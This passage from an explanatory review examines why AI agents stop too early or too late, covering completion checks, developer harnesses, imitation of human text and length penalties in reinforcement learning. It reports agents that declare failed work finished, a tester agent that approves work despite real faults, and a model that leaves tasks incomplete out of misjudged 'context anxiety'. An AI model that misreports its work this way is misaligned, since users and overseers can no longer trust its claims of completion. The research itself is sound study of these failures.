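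In about 200 other runs, the agent submitted its work as finished but had failed the task. These runs outnumber the 123 late stops, but not all of them are early stops. An agent that submits a broken configuration may have tested it carefully and misread the result, or tested the wrong thing.

Agents also waste effort on runs that were never going to succeed. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The classifiers could often predict from the first exchange with the environment which runs would fail. Ending those runs early reduced the generated text by up to 60%, but also ended about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

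### Settling before the evidence is in

Some early stops are obvious. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run by the model qwen3.7-max that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, explained what would disprove it, and then announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction". It had run no experiments, although nothing had blocked it, and it scored zero. Stopping for a reply after one stage would be normal in a conversation with a person, so the model may have carried that habit into a job where nobody was going to reply.

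Other agents finish one part of a request and overlook the rest. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tested agents with simulated users of different temperaments. In one type of failure, a request covers several items, the user confirms one, and the agent acts as though that completed the request, even though the user would have confirmed the others if asked.

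An agent that settles on an answer early but keeps working is harder to recognize. After one misleading search result, it might take ten more steps without testing its first interpretation, and its run would look careful. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) call settling early "premature commitment" when it prevents the agent from making a useful correction later.

They looked for signs of it inside Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts, and compared its internal activity across the ten runs at each step. On questions where this activity was more similar at the fourth step, the runs varied less in total length. This was largely because runs that retrieved the same text had similar internal activity and went on to behave alike.

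The similarity couldn't show whether the model had settled too soon, because questions it consistently got wrong looked much like questions it got right. Under the first marking method, it got 23 questions wrong in all ten runs. Some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently, since a more lenient comparison with the correct answers later put its accuracy at about 92%. Mehta and Datta also told the model partway through to commit to a strategy, which made its runs more uniform than adding neutral text of the same length did, but no more accurate.

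Groups of agents can also settle on an answer too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes of failed runs. Someone therefore has to check the evidence itself, because an agent's consistency or agreement among several agents doesn't show that there is enough of it.

### Requiring proof before an agent can finish

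A harness can block an agent from finishing until its evidence passes a check. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built such a check for questions that an agent answers by looking up data. Suppose the question is which of three warehouses held the most stock on May 1. Before the run, someone writes down what a complete answer must contain. To finish, the agent must submit its answer, the tool results that support it, and the calculation that links the results to the answer.

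An ordinary program then confirms that each result exists, came from a successful call, and is for the right warehouse and date. It repeats the calculation and compares its answer with the agent's. If any check fails, the program sends the agent back to work with the reason.

Liu tested this against three other ways of deciding when an agent is done. Half the runs began with all the evidence in place, and the other half began with a planted fault that the agent could still fix, such as a figure for the wrong date or a missing part of the answer.

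| Who decides that the task is complete | Stopped without support (of 66 faulty starts) | Finished with support (of 132 runs) | Failed to finish a complete task (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing completion checker | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| The same checker with its recovery procedure | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Liu's evidence check | 0 | 97 | 0 |

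The language model in the third row reduced early stopping by catching many unsupported answers, but it also caused late stopping by sending agents back to work on about a third of the tasks that were already complete. Liu's check avoided both errors because it compared the evidence with a written list of requirements, whereas the language model had to judge whether the whole record looked convincing.

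Compared with the second row, the check prevented 40 unsupported stops but produced only five more supported answers. An agent that isn't allowed to stop still has to find the missing evidence, and these runs allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls. The extra work used about 4,700 tokens per run and cost about a quarter of a cent.

Liu planted the faults on purpose, so we can't use the 40 in 66 figure to estimate how often agents stop early in ordinary use. The method also needs a complete list of requirements before the run begins. Nobody could write that list for "improve this codebase", though it is easy for the programmer's failing test, where the evidence could be a passing result recorded after the last edit.

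### What developers add to keep agents working

Large software projects fall between those two cases. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work in 2025, lists premature completion among the problems that arose when a project took more than one session. Each new session began with no memory of the last. According to a summary by the conference organizer AI Engineer, the remedy was to have a first agent turn the request into a list of features, each marked to show whether it had passed its tests, and create a file to record progress. Later agents could then see what was missing.

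If a list of the remaining work is enough to keep an agent working, the agent stopped early because it had lost track of that work, not because it had decided that a partial product was good enough. The list gives the agent information it lacked.

Anthropic later published an engineer's account of another cause, which it calls "context anxiety". Some models began wrapping up their work as they neared what they took to be their context limit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tendency was so strong that summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space didn't solve it. The harness had to start a fresh agent and pass it notes on the state of the work.

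This looks like the earlier deadline rule applied to a deadline that the model had misjudged. Habit was probably involved too, because an agent that tracked its remaining space accurately should have stopped acting as if space was short once the summary freed some. The behavior was also specific to certain models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it was gone when the company ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, which made the restarts "dead weight". These are a company's descriptions of its own products, without counts, but they are some evidence that one form of early stopping can disappear from one model to the next.

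A third cause is that agents grade their own work too generously. The same engineer asked Claude to build a program for making retro video games. Working alone, Claude built one that looked reasonable, but the game's characters didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then used three agents, one to plan the program, one to build it and one to test it. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed on what "done" would mean. One stage had 27 criteria, and the builder had to fix its work if any part of the grade fell below a threshold. The three agents produced a playable game, but at more than 20 times the cost of the single agent.

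That comparison covers only one request, and the planner also made the project much more ambitious, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tester. At first, the tester would find a real fault, decide it wasn't a big deal, and approve the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before it graded reasonably. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer replaced the test after every stage with a single test at the end, and easier projects didn't need even that.

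The builder resumed work when it received a list of faults, which fits the idea that it had stopped because it wrongly believed the job was done. Its return to work is weaker evidence about what it would prefer, since models learn to follow instructions and the harness was prompting it to continue. An agent satisfied with a mediocre game might have resumed work just as readily.

Some developers don't give the agent a list of faults. Instead, they use what they call the "Ralph Wiggum" method, in which a script keeps sending the agent back for another round. This can make an agent that would have stopped too early stop too late. When an Anthropic engineer had agents design web pages over 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, the scores rose and then leveled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle to the last one. In one case, the agent had a polished museum website after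 nine rounds. The harness ordered a tenth, and the agent discarded the design and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional gallery. The engineer was impressed, but a customer who liked the ninth version would have wanted the agent to stop there.

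## Do models learn when to stop from human writing?

One possible explanation is that agents learn when to stop by imitating people. People who finish an errand seldom go back to check it, so a model that predicts what people write would seldom do so either. Such an agent could stop without a capped goal or a penalty for extra checks.

### From the end of a document to the end of a task

Developers put a special token at the end of each text in the training data, and the model learns to predict it. Dräger (2026) notes in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* that training treats this token like any other, with no special incentive to end in the right place. A news story is more likely to end after its last quotation than halfway through a sentence, so the model learns a different probability of ending for each point in a text.

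That doesn't yet make it finish tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes asking a freshly pretrained model for the capital of France. The model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another. The same model could continue a log of passing tests with more test results.

The demonstrations used in fine-tuning teach a model to end in the right place, since each one closes with a report of success and the end-of-turn token. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) shows the effect of marking the ending in models that write chest X-ray reports. Models trained without the end token gave ending little probability near the point where the reference report ended, while training with the token produced a clear peak there. Giving the token extra weight reduced overlong reports but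 could also make reports end too early.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the programmer's agent copies the habits of a competent colleague, who runs the test, sees it pass and reports the result. They present this as a general account of AI assistants, so applying it to repeated checking is an extrapolation.

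Human writing may also understate how much people check. A programmer might rerun a repaired test four times and then save the change with the note "fix failing test". A model that learned only from such notes would check less than the programmer did.

### The probability of ending

Let *h* be the probability that the agent ends its run at a given step. If *h* is the same at every step, the chance that the agent is still running after *n* steps is

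(1 − *h*)^*n*

If the failing test now passes and *h* is 0.1, the agent has about an even chance of stopping within seven steps, close to the six extra steps that GPT-6 Luna typically took. Its chance of still running after 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. An agent like this stops without weighing its remaining doubt against anything, because a small chance of ending at each step makes stopping nearly certain over enough steps.

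The result changes if *h* falls during the run. This could happen if each extra check made the text look more like a record of endless checking, which would make another check more likely to follow. The table compares a constant *h* with two that fall.

| Probability of ending at step *n* | Still running after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
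| 1/(*n* + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last row, the agent has a 25% chance of ending at the first step, 11% at the second and 6% at the third. The share of runs still going after *n* steps is (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which approaches one half, so half of the runs never end even though the chance of ending never reaches zero.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that a text ends with probability 1 if the probabilities of ending at each step, given that it has not ended before, add up to infinity. In the second row, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In the third row, the sum never exceeds 0.65.

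### Text that doesn't end

Language models produced text that wouldn't end, years before anyone used them as agents. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the problem to the software that picks each token. Suppose that at every step a model gives a 30% probability to ending the text and 50% to repeating its last phrase. Software that picks at random according to these probabilities will end the text after about three steps on average. "Greedy" software, which always picks the most probable token, will repeat the phrase forever.

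Welleck and colleagues proved that many common designs keep the probability of ending at each step above some fixed minimum, ξ. The chance of still running after *t* tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^*t*, which shrinks to zero. But this holds only if the software can pick the end token. In their experiments with small networks trained on Wikipedia, random picking from the full vocabulary always ended the text within 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With greedy picking, one type of network was still writing after 1,500 tokens in about 12% of cases. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used greedy picking with a limit of 500 tokens, 37.91% of its continuations reached the limit.

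*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) later proved that many popular families of language models have zero probability of generating an infinite text. This guarantee still allows extremely long texts. If the chance of ending were one in a billion at every token, the average text would be a billion tokens long, and any harness would cut it off before it ended.

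Welleck and colleagues redesigned the model, as one of their remedies, so that the probability of ending rises at every token. GPT-2 then always ended within the limit, but it became worse at predicting text. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, explain why with two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." Ending is quite likely after "boy", but if a comma follows, the probability should drop sharply and stay low until the second clause is complete. Their design lets the probability rise and fall while still guaranteeing that the text ends.

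The same thing should happen in an agent's run. After writing "the test passes", the model may well end its turn. If it instead writes "let me also run the full suite", it is unlikely to stop until the suite has run. One such sentence can add several steps, even if the model had no particular doubt about the repair.

Models can also learn the usual length of a text instead of what makes it complete. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained some networks to predict the end token and others without it, then forced both to write sequences of the correct length. On a task of closing brackets, the networks trained without the token did well on sequences ten times longer than any in training, while those trained with it did much worse, partly because their internal activity depended on position in the sequence. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025)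 reviews a related failure, in which models trained on long image captions often keep writing after they have described everything relevant.

For an agent, this would mean stopping when a run is about as long as the demonstrations were, whether or not the work is finished. But Dräger's experiments show that ordinary training on marked endings can produce a stopping rule that depends on how much work is left. He trained small networks to copy a sequence a requested number of times and then end, and found that some of them kept an internal count of what remained. Altering that count made a network end one copy early in 94.4% of new sequences. These networks are far simpler than a coding agent, and counting copies is easier than judging whether a bug is gone.

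### Pretrained models as agents

If human writing alone taught models to stop after finishing, a pretrained model should do so without further training. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested six pretrained models as agents. They gave each model the first three steps of another model's run and let it continue the text, while a harness ran the commands it wrote.

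Two faults recurred. Some models submitted their work before changing any file, and some repeated the same action without making progress. The harness gave one hint for each fault and ended the run if that fault happened again. Qin and colleagues also compared the pretrained and fully trained versions of two models on the same set of real bug reports.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B, pretrained | Qwen3.5-35B, fully trained | MiMo-V2.5, pretrained | MiMo-V2.5, fully trained |
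|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

The pretrained models solved more tasks than they submitted. Even if every submission was correct, the pretrained Qwen must have left at least two in five of its successful repairs unsubmitted, and the pretrained MiMo more than one in four. The harness ended these runs when they reached 30 steps or when the model was repeating itself. Some agents may have finished the repair just before the run ended, so the figures don't show how long they continued afterward. Still, these models tested their work in most runs but often never declared it finished, so they hadn't fully learned to check their work and then stop.

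Qin and colleagues warn that this comparison is only descriptive, because the fully trained models used a different harness. Their study of a single model at successive stages of pretraining has fewer such differences. Repeated commands and abnormal endings became much less common at the stage where the developers first added records of agents at work. Training on longer texts also began then, so the records may not explain the whole decline.

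### What demonstrations change

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares one model at several points in training, using the same harness and terminal tasks each time. The developers did some of the training in an unusual order, with reinforcement learning before a final round of demonstrations. They counted an "interrupt loop" whenever the agent spent five or more turns in a row trying to interrupt, exit or kill something in the terminal.

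Reinforcement learning reduced the share of runs with such a loop only from 12.9% to 11.6%. The agent still looped, but it now varied its commands instead of resending the same ones. The demonstrations brought the share below 1%. Reinforcement learning had included no tasks of this type, so its small effect here doesn't show that it is generally weak.

The agent also learned to wait when the terminal showed nothing new. In the demonstrations, the agent waited in 70.1% of such turns, compared with none of 446 in comparable earlier training data. Waits rose from under 5% of the model's repeated commands to nearly all of them by the end of training. They already made up about half after reinforcement learning, before the model had seen those demonstrations, so the demonstrations seem to have strengthened a habit that had already begun to form.

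The agent checked its work less as training went on. Checks fell from 17.4% of its turns to 11.7%, and the average run shortened from 43.6 turns to 24.9. The agent therefore went from seven or eight checks per run to about three, even though its success rate nearly doubled. Anthropic's Fable-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a similar share of turns for checks but finished in about 11 turns, so they averaged little more than one check per run. The K2 figures cover both reinforcement learning and the final demonstrations, so we can't tell from them which of the two reduced the checking.

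Demonstrations can also make agents do more before they stop. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen and that, after an earlier stage of training, earned partial scores of 24–31% on long tasks but fully completed only 1–9% of them. Training on long, verified demonstrations raised the partial scores by 17 to 33 points. In the example runs, it also changed how the agent selected and verified source documents, a contrast that, according to the report, "concerns what counts as completion". *Agent-R²* (2026), which studies agents for office work, found that demonstrations made its models explore more. Agents that took few useful steps tended to stop before they had gathered enough evidence or checked their work.

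These results are stronger evidence that models learn when to stop by imitating demonstrations than that they learn it by imitating people. The K2 developers used two other language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to produce demonstrations. Whatever K2 learned from these demonstrations about finishing a job came from human writing indirectly, through models that other companies had already trained.

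### Loops and obsessive checkers

A model trained by imitation doesn't reliably stop, even when the model or text it imitates does. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long reasoning and sometimes loop, repeating the same text. Looping was common when the software strongly favored the most probable tokens. Smaller "student" models, which learn by imitating a larger "teacher" model's output, looped often even when their teachers rarely did. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors in learning. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and going back to an earlier step is easy, the student gives too much probability to going back.

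*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that such loops start when a model reaches an impasse, and that they occur in both pretrained models and models trained to follow instructions. This limits what imitation can explain, but a model in such a loop is usually stuck on unfinished work rather than checking a result.

People don't all stop checking at the same point. Auditors recount, pilots work through checklists, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder describe returning to the same locked door again and again. A model trained on writing about all these people could imitate any of them, so we can't predict how often it will check unless we know which people it is imitating. Marks and colleagues argue that later training selects the character. If so, later training is a large part of why models stop.

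Imitation also predicts that details irrelevant to a task might affect a model's effort if they affect people's. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from human writing to slow down before the holidays. A developer, Rob Lynch, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a significant difference according to his statistical test. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a Harvard researcher, objected that the test was unsuitable for the distribution of lengths and found no significant difference with a more suitable one. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven", and the evidence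 is too weak to count in favor of imitation.

### Separating imitation from reward

To find out how much of a habit comes from imitation, researchers need to know what data the model learned from and compare its behavior before and after reinforcement learning. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this for a different decision, when to give up on a tool that keeps failing. They trained small models from scratch on nine million puzzle games, all played by a program they had written.

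In one type of game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. When the lock changed in 5% of games, the program switched to the hammer 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models switched 22% and 56% of the time, so they had copied the program's behavior almost exactly. After reinforcement learning, they switched only 10% of the time after one failure, when another try with the key was the better choice, and 77% after two, when the hammer was better.

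Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect when the training games rarely showed the switch. When the hammer was chosen in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to use it, and reinforcement learning cut the small probability the models had given it by a quarter to a half. But with four or eight times as much reinforcement learning at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

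This may explain why coding agents don't rent a second computer to confirm a repair. If almost nobody does that in the training data, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce, even where the extra check would help. The behavior need not stay absent, because enough training could turn up those rare successes. *The persona selection model*, posted on LessWrong, likewise leaves open how humanlike models will remain as they undergo more reinforcement learning.

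A version of this experiment could test stopping. It would use training games in which the program had already succeeded and could either finish or check again. One set of models would learn from a program that checks once, and another from a program that checks ten times. If the models copied the number of checks they had seen, and still did so when the penalty for checking changed, that would be strong evidence for imitation. Reinforcement learning with a known penalty per check would then show how easily rewards can replace the copied habit.

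To run the equivalent test on a real coding agent, researchers would save the model after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after reinforcement learning. They would give each version the same repairs in the same harness and count its steps after the code first became correct, as Cim and colleagues did for finished models. Nobody seems to have published this test. Qin and colleagues changed the harness between versions, and the K2 developers kept it fixed but counted loops and checks across whole runs, including failed ones. The pretrained version would also have to be saved before developers added any records of agents at work to the training data. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned when to stop from those records or from human writing.

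## How do length penalties, token budgets and turn limits train models to stop?

Developers can use reinforcement learning to change how long a model works, by penalizing long outputs or by ending each attempt after a fixed number of tokens or turns. Many published training methods do one or both, partly because models rewarded only for correct answers tend to write more and more.

### Longer reasoning without a penalty

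*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual training on demonstrations. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Length had no effect on the reward. Over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew steadily longer, and the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also rechecked its own work more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

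The developers cut each response off at 32,768 tokens. After step 8,200 they doubled that limit, and both the length of the responses and the score jumped. Some responses had probably been hitting the old limit. A response cut off before it reaches an answer can't earn the points for a correct one, so even this training favored finishing before the limit.

R1-Zero's habit of rechecking began before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but this didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

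Some of the growth in length may come from a detail of the training formula. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer has an "advantage", *A*, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the answer has *L* tokens, the adjustment to each token is proportional to

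*A*/*L*

Suppose two of four answers are correct, so *A* is +1 for those two and −1 for the others. One correct answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 5,000. Training reinforces each token of the shorter one five times as strongly, including the token that ends it, so the model learns to end correct answers early. If the wrong answers also have 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, training discourages each token of the shorter one five times as strongly, so the model learns to keep writing when it is wrong.

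A model should therefore become briefer if it is usually right and wordier if it is usually wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues this but considers the effect small in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a later method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested part of the idea with simpler training and found that a model that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned from correct answers alone.

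Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by *L* and the standard deviation, and trained a small model with each formula. Responses grew with both formulas while the score was improving, but kept growing after the improvement slowed only with the original. The corrected formula also made wrong answers much shorter. The division by length therefore seems to explain a part of the growth that did little good. The researchers found the same division in all five open-source programs they checked for PPO, another common training method, so many developers may have unintentionally trained models to write more when wrong. That would fit the records of failed agent runs, in which many of the long runs were stuck on unfinished work, though they don't show the cause.

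### Taking points off for length

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also saw responses grow during training, and they added a penalty to stop it. As Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, explain, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets a length reward based on how it compares with the others:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

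A correct answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ or 0, whichever is lower. For four answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the rule gives these rewards:

| Length in tokens | If the answer is correct | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the special treatment of wrong answers, a model could earn points by giving up at once. The developers multiplied the length reward by a weight and added it to the reward for being correct. They left out the length reward at the start of training because it could slow the model's early progress.

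Under this rule, the reward lost for each extra token depends on how much the answers differ in length. If the four correct answers had 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,040 tokens, they would receive the same four rewards, but each extra token would reduce the reward a hundred times as much. So the penalty keeps its strength as the model's answers get shorter, and it continues to favor the shortest correct answer until shorter answers are wrong too often.

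*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes only very long responses. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty, and training cuts them off at 20,480. Between those lengths, a response of *L* tokens also receives

(16,384 − *L*)/4,096

which falls from 0 to −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through this zone and scores 0.5 instead of 1.

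Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, had the model aim for a length that the instructions specify. They added "Think for *N* tokens" to each problem, with a different *N* each time, and scored the answer as

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |*N* − *L*|

This rule penalizes a model for finishing early as well as late. If the instructions ask for 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores only 0.1, so the model has to keep going after it has the answer. The researchers then trained a second version that treats *N* as a maximum:

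(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (0.0003 × (*N* − *L*) + 0.5)

They keep the second bracket between 0 and 1. They give the value 0.0003 only for the first formula, and this example assumes the second uses the same value. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000, so a correct answer that runs slightly over the maximum still scores higher than a wrong one.

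The next table shows how the score of a correct answer changes if the model adds one more 400-token check. The weight of 0.1 for Kimi is invented, and the four answers come from the first table.

| Rule | Position of the response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5, weight 0.1 | Between the shortest and the longest answer | −0.01 |
| DAPO | Below 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| DAPO | Between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens | −0.10 |
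| L1, exact length | Below the requested length | +0.12 |
| L1, exact length | Above the requested length | −0.12 |
| L1, maximum length | Near the maximum | −0.12 |

In the earlier example of the repaired test, the first check was worth 0.05 and the fourth 0.007. A model that learned each rule perfectly would run three checks under Kimi's rule and none when it was near L1's maximum length. Under DAPO's rule it could check without penalty until it reached 16,384 tokens, and under L1's exact rule it would be rewarded for checking until it reached the requested length. Training on length can therefore teach a model to check very little or far more than the job needs, depending on a few numbers the developer picks.

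### Effects on accuracy and checking

A model that learns brevity this way seems to lose little accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The version that aimed for an exact length scored about 1% lower than the same model trained without length control, and most of the gap came from the hard AIME problems. The version with a maximum length matched the model trained without length control, often with as few as half the tokens of the exact-length version, because it could use fewer on easy problems.

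When the token budget shrank, the model cut its checking by a larger proportion than it cut the response as a whole. Words that signal self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones, while most words that signal exploration were somewhat less frequent. This is the most direct evidence that training on length affects how much a model checks its work, although counting words is only a rough measure of checking.

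Extra length alone doesn't improve answers. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small model for length made its responses longer but no more accurate.

Several developers have used rules like these in their own models. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with both of L1's formulas, using the exact version for about 300 steps and then the maximum version for about 100. It set five token budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026), a review, describes a milder approach in LG's EXAONE-4.0. The developers first trained the model on ordinary and reasoning answers together, then on preferences between responses, aiming for brevity as well as correctness and consistent language.

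### Scoring a run that reaches the limit

Every training run has some limit on length, and the developer has to decide how to score attempts that reach it. If a truncated attempt counts as a failure, the model learns to finish sooner, but training discourages everything in the attempt, including any sound reasoning. If the developer instead leaves truncated attempts out of training, the model isn't penalized for sound reasoning that was cut off, but nothing in those attempts teaches it to avoid continuing longer than necessary.

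*DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME when truncated responses counted as failures during training. Leaving those responses out of training raised the score to 36%. Another change, unrelated to length, raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. The developers added these changes one after another, so we can't tell what the gradual penalty would have done alone.

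*VL Norm* (2025) compared the choices using a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. As expected, leaving out truncated responses produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest. Neither improved the score. The paper suggests that the penalty kept responses so short that the model explored too little. The effect on length is therefore easier to predict than the effect on accuracy, which probably depends on how long a response the task needs.

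Training usually also limits the number of turns an agent can take. Suppose the programmer's agent repairs the failing test at turn 9 and then has the same probability of ending its run at each turn after that. The table shows how often it would reach the turn limit without having submitted the finished repair.

| Probability of ending at each turn | Limit of 15 turns | Limit of 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
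| 0.1 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | practically 0% |

If unsubmitted repairs count as failures, an agent in the top row loses many points by continuing after it has finished the repair, so training will raise its probability of ending. This effect weakens quickly as the agent improves. With a limit of 30 turns and a probability of 0.3, the agent almost never runs out of turns, so it has little to gain by stopping sooner. Training with such a limit would produce an agent that usually takes a few unnecessary steps after it has succeeded, which is roughly how the better coding agents behave.

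The limit has no such effect if the harness grades the code as it stands when the turns run out, because a finished repair then counts whether or not the agent has submitted it. Excluding truncated runs from training also removes most of the reason to stop. And because the limit counts turns, an agent could learn to pack several checks into one turn instead of doing fewer checks.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies DAPO's method to coding agents, including a penalty that grows once a run passes a set length, and adapts the reward to jobs with many turns. But there seem to be no published experiments that change only the turn limit and count how many steps an agent takes after succeeding. The calculation above shows what effect a limit could have, and the measurements from mathematics make that effect plausible, but neither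 shows how much of a real coding agent's stopping is due to it.

### Budgets at the time of use

Users can also influence how long a trained model works, because many commercial models now have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. L1 shows one way to train such a setting, by giving the model instructions about length and rewarding it for following them.

Models follow a token budget less reliably when they haven't been trained to meet one exactly. In *Plan and Budget* (2025), an overall token budget reduced the average output of QwQ-32B from about 3,520 tokens to 2,570 and that of a DeepSeek model from about 2,110 to 1,530. The output of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 711 to 636 in one comparison but rose from 535 to 579 in another. Even L1, whose average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, which it was trained on, was 20–40% off on other kinds of questions.

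Software can also override a model's decision to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. When the trained model tried to end its reasoning, their software blocked the token that marks the end and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait" was added, it counted again and found three.

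The researchers compared the model's results with and without this method, which they call budget forcing.

| Test | Stops on its own | With budget forcing | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

So the model had been stopping when more work could still have helped, though not by much. On AIME, the gains flattened after the software had blocked six attempts to stop, and blocking too many could send the model into repetitive loops. By the sixth, the model had roughly run out of useful checks because it could only reread its own reasoning, whereas the classical argument assumes that an agent can always find another check that helps.

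The same method works on models that produce images. In *UniT* (2026), when the model is about to stop before a set number of editing rounds, the software blocks the end token and adds "Let's edit the image".

Forcing a model to stop early does more harm than training it to work within a budget. When Aggarwal and Welleck used the s1 method to hold a model to 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20–25 percentage points below L1, which was trained with token budgets, at the same length. The forced ending depended only on the token count and often cut the reasoning off in the middle, while L1 had learned to plan for a short answer and could stop at a sensible point.

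### When the model misjudges its budget

A budget can affect a model even when nobody mentions one, as the "context anxiety" of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around that model in September 2025, and *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes it as the first model the company had seen that tracked its own context window. The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to judge that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low.

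Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't prevent this, so Cognition had to add reminders at the end of the prompt as well. The model behaved normally when Cognition switched on a version with room for a million tokens but let it use only 200,000.

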